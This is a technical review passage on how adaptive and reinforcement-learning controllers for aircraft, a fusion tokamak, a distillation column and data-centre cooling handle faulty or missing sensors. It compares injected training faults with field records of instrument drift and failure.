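NASA next tried adaptive laws that engineers could analyse more easily. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, compared three on an F/A-18. The simplest had essentially one adaptive number *θ* for pitch and one for roll. The controller added *θp* to the commanded acceleration, where *p* is the measured rate, and updated *θ* by

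d*θ*/d*t* = Γ*kep*.

Here *e* is the reference model's rate minus the measured rate, Γ is the learning speed and *k* is a positive constant. This law worked well in simulation when *θ* could represent the change in the aircraft. For other changes, or when the pilot made rapid inputs, some error always remained, so *θ* kept changing until the control surfaces could not move fast enough and the aircraft became unstable.

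The second law slowed learning during large motions and added a damping term. In simplified form, it is

d*θ*/d*t* = Γ(*kep* − *cp*²*θ*)/(1 + *np*²),

where *c* and *n* are positive constants. The third law also estimated a separate disturbance. The simulated failures included a severe loss of damping in pitch or roll, and movements in one axis that disturbed the other.

*Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports ten flights in 2011. The simpler controllers improved handling about as much as the F-15's network had, but the flights showed several ways in which pilot and controller could work against each other. The team identified design changes to prevent these conflicts.

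Six F/A-18 flights in 2013 tested an adaptive controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket. The controller met its main objectives, including keeping simulated vibrations within limits. But when a pilot steered aggressively to follow a target more closely, the controller treated the inputs as a vibration and lowered the gain, which could lead to a pilot-induced oscillation.

Like the F-15 design, Caltech's Neural-Fly (2022) adjusts a set of weights in flight, but its weights multiply the outputs of a network trained on earlier flights. It flew a real drone through strong artificial winds, which tested its response to a disturbance rather than to a faulty sensor. Wafi's 2026 quadcopter controller estimates sensor faults but ran only in simulation. Ko and Shafieezadeh's learned filter, also from 2026, used recordings of real drone flights, so its estimates did not steer the drone.

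### Adapting to a wrong sensor

The F-15 and F/A-18 controllers adapted to the difference between a reference model and a sensor reading, so they needed the sensor to be accurate. If a gyro shows only half the true pitch rate and the pilot commands 10 degrees per second, the measured response is too weak. The controller then strengthens its commands until the gyro reads 10, at which point the aircraft is pitching at 20. Ordinary integral action produces the same error, but an adaptive controller also stores the error in its weights, which are then wrong if the system switches to a healthy gyro.

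A constant bias can do more damage. Take the simplest F/A-18 law with no roll command, so that the reference rate is zero and *e* = −*p*. The update becomes

d*θ*/d*t* = −Γ*kp*²,

which is never positive. With a biased gyro, the controller has to roll the aircraft to bring the reading to zero. The aircraft's natural damping resists this roll, so a small reading remains and *θ* keeps falling. A falling *θ* strengthens the feedback, which can eventually make the aircraft unstable. The damping term in the second law stops the fall at *θ* = −*k*/*c*, so it limits the harm but does not remove the bias.

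These results come from calculations rather than flight tests. On most aircraft, a vote between duplicate gyros should reject a single faulty one before the adaptive law can respond to it. Software in a plant should likewise check the sensor before letting the controller adapt.

### What carries over to plants

The F-8 checked its gyros by comparing a rate with the change it should produce, and this method should also work well for duplicated flowmeters. Suppose the example tank has two inlet flowmeters and one starts to read 0.5 m³ per hour too high. The two then disagree, and the level predicted from the faulty one rises 50 mm an hour faster than the level sensor shows. Normal errors of up to 10 mm an hour each in the inlet and outlet readings explain at most 20 mm of this, so the software could identify the faulty flowmeter in about an hour.

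The reverse check is much weaker. If one of two level sensors drifts by 10 mm a day, the two readings differ by 150 mm after 15 days. The flowmeters cannot show which sensor is wrong, because the same normal errors can add up to 480 mm in a single day. The test for the F-8's altimeters had a similar limitation, since it responded only to a change in bias. The F-8 pilots injected drifts that grew to the full size of *μ* in one second, so those flights provide little evidence about a drift that lasts for weeks.

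The F-8's calculated values had to be accurate only for the few seconds between detecting a fault and identifying the bad sensor, after which the aircraft could use the healthy one. Deckert cites this as an advantage over discarding both sensors and flying on a calculated value. A plant with a single level sensor has no second sensor to switch to, so its calculated value may have to remain accurate until somebody repairs the sensor.

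Switching back to a conventional controller also helps less in a plant than it did on the F-15. The F-15's pilots had three ways to disengage the experimental controller, and the conventional controller that took over still had good sensors. If a tank's only level sensor is stuck, a conventional PID controller will use the same false reading. A plant needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor, such as matching the outflow to the inflow for a limited time.

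The flight tests with damaged control surfaces are the most relevant to stuck valves. When the F-15's left tail surface froze, the right one and the ailerons compensated for it. But many process loops have only one valve, so if it sticks, an adaptive law has no other actuator to use.

A plant also gives an adaptive controller less to learn from than the F-15 flights did. The F-15's pilots made deliberate manoeuvres to train the network, and engineers watched from a control room. A plant may stay near its setpoint for weeks with nobody watching the weights. If the weights kept changing during that time, as they did on the F-15, the controller could become unsuitable long before the next large disturbance revealed the problem.

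The F-15's network had to adapt within seconds or minutes, but industrial plants change slowly enough that they can often wait for a laboratory sample or a manual measurement. An adaptive controller could calculate new weights but keep using the old ones until such a measurement confirmed that the process had changed and the sensor was reading correctly.

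## Trials of learned controllers on physical plants

Very few learned controllers have run a physical plant with sensors missing. The best-documented case is a 2026 experiment on DIII-D, a fusion machine in San Diego, in which a policy worked without 29 per cent of its magnetic sensors. Companies have run learned controllers for much longer in chemical production and cooling, but they have published little about what happens when instruments fail.

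### Plasma control with 114 magnetic sensors

DIII-D is a tokamak, which uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas (a plasma) inside a ring-shaped vessel. Usually, a program reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic readings, and a linear controller then adjusts the magnet coils to correct the shape. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) that missing sensors degrade the reconstruction unpredictably, and that engineers have to adjust its settings by hand between shots for each new pattern of failures.

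Their policy replaces both steps with one neural network without memory. It receives readings from 71 magnetic probes and 43 flux loops, along with 20 coil currents, the plasma current, and 11 numbers that describe the desired shape. It sends commands to the coils' power supplies. It trained in a simulator for a million one-millisecond steps, about 17 minutes of plasma time. Every quarter of a second, the program picked a new target from 120 shapes recorded in earlier experiments.

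The simulator computed the reward from the true plasma shape, using two errors. The shape error is the average distance of eight boundary points from their targets. The x-point error is the distance from its target of the point where the boundary crosses itself, near the bottom of the vessel. An error of *d* centimetres scores

2/(1 + 19^(*d*/8)),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.1 at 8 cm. The reward gives more weight to the lower of the two scores, so the policy cannot neglect one error to improve the other. As with the floating robot, the critic received the true errors during training. Without this information, the x-point error in one comparison rose from 2.5 to 3.4 cm.

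### How much did dropout help?

At the start of each training episode, the program hid each of the 114 probes and loops with probability 0.3 and kept the same ones hidden until the episode ended. It replaced each hidden reading with that sensor's running mean. The policy received no mask, but these were still announced faults, because the software needed a list of which readings to replace. On DIII-D, engineers supplied that list by inspecting the sensors before each shot, and it contained 33 of the 114 sensors. These were real losses, unlike the injected faults in most other tests.

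Sorokin and colleagues first tested several policies in the simulator with those 33 sensors missing. The table gives average errors over all 120 shapes. Its second column gives the range that random hiding would produce in about 95 per cent of episodes.

| Training | Sensors hidden in training | Shape error | X-point error | Standard deviation of x-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the exact list | 33 | 3.4 cm | 2.0 cm | Not given |
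| Hidden with probability 0.1 | 5–18 | 5.4 cm | Not given | Not given |
| Hidden with probability 0.3 | 24–44 | 4.1 cm | 2.6 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Hidden with probability 0.5 | 46–68 | 3.9 cm | Not given | 15.4 cm |
| Hidden with probability 0.7 | 70–90 | Not given | Not given | 18.2 cm |

Policies trained at the two highest rates sometimes lost the required configuration, so the plasma rested against the wall and the x-point error became very large. A rate of 0.3 worked best overall, but it was also the only rate that regularly hid about as many sensors as were actually missing. A machine with 10 or 60 missing sensors might need a different rate.

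An appendix to the paper casts doubt on whether dropout helped. It compares four versions of the training algorithm, all supposedly trained without dropout and tested with the same 33 sensors missing. The full version had a shape error of 4.0 cm and an x-point error of 2.5 cm, practically the same as the policy trained with dropout at 0.3. If that is right, dropout did not help when these sensors were missing. Oddly, it would also mean that a policy trained without dropout did better than one trained with a little.

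This could be due to chance. The paper reports eight training runs for the four dropout rates and the four versions, apparently one for each, so the 5.4 cm at a dropout rate of 0.1 might come from one unlucky run. The description could also be wrong, and the four versions were in fact trained with dropout. Training each policy several times, with and without dropout, would settle the question.

A policy could plausibly tolerate the loss of 33 magnetic sensors without special training, because the other 81 still surround the plasma and neighbouring sensors measure similar fields. The real Cassie robot had far fewer sensors to fall back on, and losing one shin encoder made the ordinary policy fail.

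The title's phrase "arbitrary sensor subsets" is too broad, because the policy's accuracy depended on which sensors remained. When Sorokin and colleagues kept a random selection of about half the magnetic sensors, the shape error of the policy trained at 0.3 rose to 8.1 cm. The error was 5.7 cm when they instead kept the sensors that most influenced the network's estimate of the shape. Many of these sensors are near the inner wall, where the gap between plasma and vessel is smallest.

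Independent dropout also rarely simulates failures that affect neighbouring sensors together. If six probes share a cable, the chance that the program hides all six in the same episode is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. A million steps make up only 1,000 full-length episodes, so the policy might never train for a cut in that cable.

### Two discharges on the real machine

The policy then controlled two discharges (single pulses of plasma). It held the plasma's centre at a radius of 1.685 m in one and 1.660 m in the other, where it also moved the x-point inwards from 1.36 to 1.31 m. The next table gives the shape error followed by the x-point error, in centimetres. The second simulator is an independent program that can also run DIII-D's usual controller.

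| Target | Policy, training simulator | Policy, second simulator | Usual controller, second simulator | Policy, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at 1.685 m | 4.02, 1.03 | 4.50, 2.76 | 1.87, 1.04 | 3.41, 6.91 |
| X-point at 1.36 m | 4.19, 1.47 | 3.42, 2.50 | 2.73, 1.42 | 2.58, 2.80 |
| X-point at 1.31 m | 5.59, 2.08 | 3.73, 2.63 | 2.65, 2.76 | 3.16, 4.15 |

The policy kept the plasma in the required configuration throughout both discharges without further training. Its shape error was smaller on the machine than in either simulator, but its x-point error was larger. In the second simulator, the usual controller was more accurate than the policy in five of the six comparisons. Sorokin and colleagues argue that their policy's advantage is its tolerance of missing sensors, but they report no test of the usual controller with sensors missing. They also ran no discharge with a policy trained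 without dropout. The discharges show that a learned policy can control a real plasma with many sensors missing, but not that dropout made this possible.

The x-point error of 6.91 cm is the largest gap between simulation and machine. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset. Engineers have calibrated the usual reconstruction program to absorb such an offset, but the policy reads the raw values. If the offset exists, it is a silent bias, which dropout does not train a policy to handle. Training replaced readings with their means and added small random noise, but never added a lasting error.

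The offset is only one possible explanation. The other discharge used the same machine, and its x-point error was at first only 0.3 cm larger than in the second simulator, so an offset would have to matter much more at one plasma position than at another 2.5 cm away. The policy also has an output that estimates its shape error. In the discharge with the large x-point error, the boundary points calculated from this output were on average only 1.43 cm from the usual program's boundary. The policy's estimate of the overall shape was therefore good, but an average over eight points can hide a large error at one of them. Adding constant offsets to the simulated readings would show whether they can produce an x-point error of this size.

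Sorokin and colleagues did not test a sensor failing partway through either discharge, and they leave that case to future work. If a probe got stuck during a discharge, the policy would keep receiving its false reading because the probe would not be on the list of missing sensors.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned controller for more than four years on a distillation column that purifies butadiene. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk about the controller by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller, sponsored the article. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID controllers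 nor more advanced conventional methods had automated these adjustments.

Yokogawa trained the policy in a simulator of the plant, which took about 30 trials according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked the policy against past operating data, including periods with problems, and against live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, no operator had to take over and the column made no off-specification product.

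Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's permanent adoption after about a year of tests. The controller had worked while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa also reports that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* mentions a new version of the model that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. It is therefore unclear how large a change any one version has handled.

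A longer trial is more likely to include sensor faults. Suppose the controller reads ten instruments, each of which fails about once in five years. The chance of at least one failure in 35 days is 17 per cent, so the first trial could easily have had none. Four years of service would include about eight on average. Sakura said that the controller had run for four years without problems related to the model, but a failed transmitter might count as an instrument problem instead. In their written accounts, neither company describes how the controller responds to a failed sensor or reports how many have failed. Matching the plant's maintenance records with the valve movements at the time could probably show both.

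Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the companies checked the model against published Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. The guidelines were not fully independent of the companies, because the committee that wrote them included a manager from the plant's owner and one from Yokogawa.

A machine-learning system from the Japanese companies Chiyoda and Seibu Oil predicts one sensor's value from other plant data and warns operators of faults in instruments and equipment (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples*, 2021). This is analytical redundancy, but people decide whether to repair the instrument or change the operation.

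### Reinforcement learning as a standard function

In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the learned policy runs in the same controller hardware as the ordinary control loops. Operators monitor it from their usual screens, much like a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many more plants could now adopt learned control without a separate integration project.

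The new version also includes a learned estimator, which calculates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows operators how much each input contributed to the result. A plant could use the estimate to check an analyser for drift or to replace its reading after a failure, but Le Fil IA mentions neither use. It also mentions no rule for what the learned controller does when an input is marked as bad. Conventional control systems can switch a PID loop to manual in that case. The same rule would suit a learned controller, but it would help only when the faulty input has been marked.

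Larger installations are already running. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its learned controllers had begun operating at an Aramco gas facility. Le Fil IA identifies the site as Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where the controllers run the unit that removes acid gases. Early measurements show that the unit uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity. These savings don't show whether the controllers tolerate bad or missing sensor data, because a plant can save steam for months without any important sensor failing.

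The EU's AI Act may lead some plants to examine sensor faults more closely. According to Le Fil IA, software that only optimises or automates a process does not count as a safety component under the Act unless its failure would endanger health and safety. To decide whether a controller that moves valves is a safety component, a plant would have to work out what the controller could do in response to a false sensor reading.

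### Learned control of cooling systems

In 2018, Google gave a learned system direct control of cooling in some of its data centres. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, DeepMind explained that the system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use. It chose the actions predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints, and rejected those whose predicted effects were too uncertain. Rejecting uncertain actions could help when a sensor reading is far outside the training data, but a reading with a small bias would probably look normal.

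In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) extended this work to two commercial sites, where their controller saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one and 13 per cent at the other. They list observations that change over time as one difficulty of such systems. Retraining on recent data can hide a drifting sensor, as it can with models that rebuild readings.

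Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on recorded data and ran it in a working data centre for 2,000 hours. It cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 per cent without breaking any operating limits. Like the Fadhili results, these measure efficiency in ordinary operation, so they are weak evidence of how well the controller tolerates sensor faults.

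### Fallback when a reading is wrong

The table compares the protection that the developers describe for the three systems with the most detail.

| System | Missing or doubtful readings | Limits on the controller | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D | Engineers list missing sensors before the shot, and software replaces their readings with the mean | Power supply limits; no backup controller | Not described |
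| ENEOS column | Not described | Fixed rules limit the controller, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active | Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional operation |
| Google data centres | The system rejects actions with uncertain effects | The local control system checks every action | Operators can leave AI mode, and conventional rules take over |

Limits on a controller's output delay the effects of a false reading but may not prevent an accident. Suppose the level sensor on the example tank sticks at 1.95 m and a rule stops the controller from closing the outlet valve below 20 per cent. The tank would fill in an hour with the valve fully shut, but takes about two hours and 40 minutes with it at 20 per cent, because some liquid still leaves. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the fault. An interlock can stop the inflow automatically, but it needs its own sensor,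 which the level alarms at Buncefield did not have.

Operator takeover also depends on somebody recognising the fault, which a learned controller can make harder. During the 35-day trial in Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa describes this as early nervousness that faded with experience. A false reading can also cause strange valve movements, and operators who have learned to trust such movements may wait longer to intervene. A plant could reduce this risk by letting operators stop the AI without asking anyone and by showing an independent check of the main sensors beside the AI's commands.

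If operators at Yokkaichi stop the AI, they have to adjust the two valves by hand again, using the same instruments. After four years of automatic control, some will have had little practice. ENEOS also has to replace experienced staff as they retire, so manual control will stay a reliable fallback only if the plant keeps training people to do it.

The six months when operators entered the AI's recommendations by hand would have been a good time to test sensor faults. Engineers could have sent the AI a second copy of the live readings with a bias, a drift or a stuck value added, and recorded its recommendations without carrying them out, which would have posed no danger to the plant. The test would have shown only the AI's first response to each fault, because the real column would not have reacted to it, but that is enough to detect a controller that shuts a valve when a level sensor sticks.

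## Field records of instrument failure compared with injected faults

Anyone who injects a sensor fault, in a simulator or on a live plant, must choose when it starts, how large it is and how long it lasts. Field records can supply these numbers for some instruments. The most detailed records come from wastewater plants, nuclear plants and offshore oil and gas installations, and they differ a great deal.

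### pH sensors in treated urine

Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, exposed 12 sensors of five types to treated urine in a 731-day experiment. They removed the sensors 47 times to test them in solutions of pH 4.01 and 7.00, so they knew the true value at each test.

A pH sensor produces a voltage that changes by about 59 mV per pH unit. This sensitivity stayed close to its ideal value in all the sensors that worked. However, the offset, a shift in the voltage that is the same at every pH, drifted in all eight commercial sensors. The drift was initially in the same direction, and in nearly all the sensors it began on the day of installation. After a year without calibration, the best commercial type could show 7.4 when the true pH was 7, and two other types could show 8.3. Sensors of the fourth type shifted by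 the equivalent of 0.3 and 0.8 pH units within days, which the manufacturer attributes to the high ammonium concentration. Four prototypes of a fifth type hardly drifted, but three failed, after one day, three months and five months.

A duplicate sensor of the same type would have given little warning of drift. Engineers at Eawag, the Swiss institute that ran the experiment, recalibrate a sensor when its error exceeds 0.1 to 0.4 pH units, depending on its use. Pairs of the same type first differed by 0.1 units after 79, 127 and 309 days, and by then the sensors' errors were already larger than 0.1 units. Different types drifted at different speeds, so the difference between two of them grew roughly in line with their errors. A plant that wants two pH sensors would therefore do better to buy two different types.

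A difference between two sensors' readings does not show which sensor is wrong. De Guzman and Encarnacion, in *Performance comparison of a self-cleaning and a conventional pH electrode*, report average pH readings of 6.93 and 6.12 from two sensors that ran side by side for 97 days at a plant in Manila.

A drifting pH sensor still measures changes in pH correctly because its sensitivity is stable, and some methods may need little else. *Benchmarking Soft Sensors for Remote Monitoring of On-Site Wastewater Treatment Plants* cites earlier work by the same team in which unmaintained pH and oxygen sensors could give estimates of treatment performance as accurate as those from maintained sensors.

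### Oxygen sensors under biofilm

Samuelsson (2021), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, let biofilm grow for seven months on two oxygen sensors at a Stockholm plant, one optical and one membrane-based. Each hung about a metre from a reference sensor that staff cleaned by hand, usually every week. All the sensors also had automatic air cleaning every two hours.

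The optical sensor read too high in all six test periods. Its error grew steadily for two to four weeks and then accelerated, at times exceeding 2 mg/L. The membrane sensor mostly read too low, with a smaller error that grew steadily. The optical sensor's error reached 0.3 mg/L in less than a week in summer, while the membrane sensor's took more than 60 days in winter. Samuelsson cites an earlier experiment in which an optical sensor read 0.6 to 0.8 mg/L too low, so the direction of the error may not be fixed for each sensor type.

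The effect of a sensor error on control depends on its direction. If an oxygen sensor reads too high, the controller aerates too little and leaves the bacteria short of oxygen. If it reads too low, the controller wastes energy on aeration. With fault injection that draws positive and negative errors equally often, half of the training faults would be in a direction that a particular sensor's errors may never take.

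### Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants calibrate their transmitters by applying known pressures, usually every 18 months to two years. Technicians record the output before any adjustment ("as found") and after it ("as left"). Coble, Hashemian and colleagues (2012), in *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, give the standard formula:

drift = (as found now − as left last time) / span × 100%.

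In one example, a transmitter with a span of 0.793 volts drifted from 0.994 to 0.992 volts in 18 months, a change of −0.25 per cent of its span. More than 90 per cent of transmitters stay within their limits from one refuelling to the next.

Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021) summarises several drift studies. The first covered 1,139 instruments at 18 US plants between 1975 and 1996. Errors were as likely to be positive as negative, and transmitters measuring the same quantity did not tend to drift together. A later study of more than 20,000 calibration records from 41 reactors found that most transmitters showed no sign of drift that grew with time.

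This is almost the opposite of the pH results. One likely reason is that the same liquid wears the sensing surface of every pH electrode in the same way. A drift generator based on one kind of instrument would therefore simulate drift in the other poorly.

Pressure transmitters in nuclear plants can still share a defect. GPUN, which operated a reactor at Three Mile Island, had to search its calibration records for signs that transmitters of a suspect model were losing their fill oil, the liquid that carries pressure to the sensing element. It had only one or two sets of data for a few of the transmitters.

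A calculation that assumes independence can badly understate such a risk. To set a maximum calibration interval, Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation multiplies the separate probabilities that each transmitter needs adjustment, then multiplies by the chance that all the errors have the same sign. For four transmitters at 10 per cent each, this gives

0.1⁴ × 1/8 = 1 in 80,000.

If 15 per cent of the errors came from a cause that affected all four, the probability would be at least 0.15 × 0.1, or 1.5 per cent.

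### Failures on offshore installations

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) suggest the figure of 15 per cent for process transmitters. They worked with the staff of six oil and gas installations to review three to four years of maintenance records. The table counts failures that would have stopped a transmitter from triggering a safety action and that automatic checks had not detected. The last two columns are calculated from their counts and operating hours.

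| Transmitter | Number in service | Undetected failures | Average time between failures of one transmitter | Share that failed with others from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 346 | 54 | 26 years | 24% |
| Pressure | 917 | 44 | 84 years | 30% |
| Flow | 114 | 11 | 40 years | 55% |
| Temperature | 369 | 3 | About 500 years | 0% |

Nine of the level transmitters failed in a single event. The shares are higher than the suggested 15 per cent partly because they include every failure in a shared event, even if the event affected few of the neighbouring transmitters.

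The Swedish ammonia sensor that Rosen and colleagues studied broke down about 19 times a year, roughly 10,000 times the rate for offshore temperature transmitters. No single dropout rate could represent both instruments, even though the two sources define failure differently. The offshore table leaves out obvious failures, and most of the Swedish breakdowns were probably obvious.

### Field faults beside injected ones

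| Property | Field records | Common practice in training |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Commercial pH sensors drifted from installation; prototypes failed after one day to five months | At the start of an episode or at a random step, with correct readings before it |
| Duration | Until someone cleans, calibrates or replaces the sensor, which can take weeks or more than a year | One step to one episode |
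| Size | 0.4 to 1.3 pH units after a year; 0.3 to more than 2 mg/L of oxygen within weeks; usually within limits for nuclear transmitters | Complete loss, small errors in every reading, or large random ones |
| Direction | The same for all commercial pH sensors in the first year; mostly opposite for two oxygen sensors; random for nuclear transmitters | Random, or the worst direction an adversary can find |
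| Dependence between sensors | Strong for pH; 29% of the undetected offshore failures had a common cause; little sign of it in nuclear drift | Usually independent, sometimes in groups |
| Dependence on plant state | Fouling varied with the season and pH drift with the chemistry | Usually none |
| Repair | Cleaning, adjustment or replacement, which can introduce new errors | The correct reading returns at once |

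About 5 per cent of transmitters at Sizewell B came out of a maintenance outage with errors that technicians had introduced, according to a study that Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation quotes. A simulator could include these errors by adding a new random bias after a small share of repairs.

### When the plant causes the fault

With random masks, a sensor is equally likely to fail whatever the plant is doing. In the field, conditions that make a process hard to control can also damage its instruments. In Stockholm, biofilm grew faster in summer. In the urine experiment, four pH sensors of two types nearly stopped drifting for about four months, starting around the time the researchers began adding nitrite to the reactor. They suspect the changed chemistry was responsible.

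A transmitter can also go out of range during the upset it is meant to measure, as the one at Texas City did. Suppose the level transmitter on the example tank covers only 0 to 2.5 m, and the control system marks any higher level as missing. A policy trained with random masks mostly loses the reading when the level is near 2.00 m, so it learns to respond to the mask (0, 1, 1) by matching the outflow to the inflow and waiting. On the real tank, the same mask appears when the level passes 2.5 m, and the policy should open the valve wide.

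Matching inflow and outflow would keep the tank too full until something else went wrong. Leaving the valve alone would be worse, because inflow exceeds outflow by 6 m³ per hour and the tank would be full in two and a half hours. A policy with memory could use the last readings, such as 2.48 m and rising, but only if its training included lost readings of this kind.

Links between faults and operating conditions are easy to add in a simulator. The program hides the reading whenever the true level exceeds 2.5 m, and also at random times to represent cut cables. For fouling, it can make the bias grow faster when the simulated water is warm or the load is high. Without this link, high load and a fouled sensor coincide too rarely in training. If each occurs independently in 10 per cent of episodes, they occur together in 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if every fouled sensor comes with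 high load.

### Two days without a sensor

Suppose a sensor fails once in two years and takes two days to repair. It is unavailable for

2/730 = 0.27 per cent of the time.

If the controller acts once a minute, however, each outage lasts 2 × 1,440 = 2,880 steps.

| | This sensor | Independent 30% dropout at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings lost | 0.27% | 30% |
| Average gap | 2,880 steps | 1.4 steps |
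| Chance that 2,880 given readings in a row are all lost | About 0.27% at most | About 1 in 10¹⁵⁰⁶ |

The dropout removes 110 times the share of readings lost in the field records, and its gaps are 1/2,000 as long. The flickering sensors in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' tests have the same problem, with group outages averaging 1.1 steps.

Injecting outages more often than they occur in the field can improve training. At the true rate, an outage would start in only one of every 730 one-day episodes, so the policy would have almost no outages to learn from. If a mask marks the sensor as missing, the best response to an outage hardly depends on how rare outages are, so extra examples mainly speed up learning. They hurt performance if the network is too small to do well both with and without the sensor, or if the policy learns to keep a large safety margin for outages that seldom happen.

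Fault frequency matters more for silent faults, because the policy has to distinguish false readings from correct ones. For example, a suspicious pattern might appear in 80 per cent of readings from a faulty sensor and 2 per cent of those from a healthy one. If the sensor is faulty 0.27 per cent of the time, about 10 per cent of the readings with this pattern come from a faulty sensor. If faults are present 30 per cent of the time in training, that share rises to 94 per cent. A policy trained this way would ignore many correct readings once deployed.

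If the injected outages last only a minute or two, a policy can simply wait them out and doesn't have to learn to handle long ones. Over two days, a flowmeter error of 0.1 m³ per hour changes the tank level by 48 cm, so even perfectly matched flow readings do not keep the level safe. Before then, the controller needs to get a manual level measurement or widen its safety margin, and a policy that has seen only short gaps has had no reason to learn to do either. To save computing time, some training episodes can start a day into an outage, with the level error that would have built up by then.

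Silent faults can last far longer than two days. According to Coble and colleagues, 5 to 10 per cent of transmitters are out of tolerance when technicians check them. If the checks are 18 months apart and the errors begin at random times, the average error has lasted nine months, or about 390,000 one-minute steps, by the time it is found. A transmitter would then be out of tolerance 2.5 to 5 per cent of the time, 9 to 18 times the 0.27 per cent for the sensor with two-day repairs.

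### Fault generators fitted to records

Rosen and colleagues could not identify drift in their ammonia record, but Ohmura and colleagues could fit a drift model directly because they had test results from solutions of known pH. They first tried a version of the drift model used in the wastewater benchmarks, in which the offset stays constant until some day and then changes at a fixed rate. For almost every commercial sensor, the best-fitting start of the drift was before the first test, so there was no initial period of constant offset.

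Their alternative, integrated Brownian motion, lets the drift rate itself wander. In daily steps, it amounts to

rate tomorrow = rate today + a random change,

error tomorrow = error today + rate today.

Sensor drift can slow down or reverse, as it did in one sensor type after 480 and 630 days. If the starting drift rate is known, the standard deviation of the error grows with time to the power 1.5, so waiting four times as long between calibrations makes it eight times as large.

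This model fitted three commercial sensor types clearly better than the benchmark's version. For the fourth, which spent only six months in the reactor, the two models fitted equally well. Ohmura and colleagues judged the fit by eye, on the same data they had used to set the parameters. Their results are a good reason to replace the benchmark's drift model for such sensors, but they did not test a controller, and it is not yet known whether a policy trained on the new model would tolerate real drift better.

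Researchers could also replay recorded errors. *Benchmark data* (Samuelsson, Björk and colleagues, 2018) provides the oxygen readings from the fouling experiments, with one value per second from each test sensor and its reference. Subtracting the reference gives an error curve that a program can add to simulated readings. Because the data cover only two test sensors, a policy could easily learn their quirks, so it would need testing on other instruments.

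### Biases in the records

Calibration records usually do not show when a fault began or how it developed. A jump on the first day and a slow drift over 18 months can produce the same two recorded values, and an error that comes and goes between calibrations does not appear in the records.

The reference can also be wrong. In one of the Stockholm test periods, the apparent error of the membrane sensor changed when staff cleaned the reference sensor, so the reference had been fouled too. At Sizewell B, manual calibration found 12 transmitters out of tolerance that online monitoring had passed, and all 12 read too high. If high and low errors were equally likely, the chance of all 12 having the same sign would be about 1 in 2,000. The study's suggested explanation is a bias in the test equipment. Shared drift would produce the same pattern, although the investigators found specific reasons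 for 11 of the 12 cases.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. OREDA (2018), an oil industry project that collects reliability data, separates critical failures, which end a function at once, from degraded and incipient ones. A slowly drifting sensor belongs in one of the last two classes, so a critical failure rate excludes it. For *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) used records from 54 facilities, mostly offshore, and had experts classify the failures by hand. They warn that data from scheduled tests alone can make equipment look too reliable, because they normally omit failures that staff discover between tests. Hauge and colleagues found that plants had often not recorded multiple failures as having a common cause.

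Much of the evidence also depends on companies with an interest in the results. The manufacturer Endress+Hauser supplied the pH sensors for free, and a confidentiality agreement prevents disclosure of their exact types, so a plant cannot look up the results for its own sensors. Analysis and Measurement Services, which collected the nuclear studies and carried out one of them, sells the monitoring that relies on transmitters not drifting together.

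There is less field data for buildings. Xu and colleagues cite a figure for the share of air-conditioning faults that are bias or drift, but that figure doesn't show how large the faults are or how long they last. Maintenance logs also lack this information for errors nobody noticed, so they probably undercount slow drift more than any other fault.
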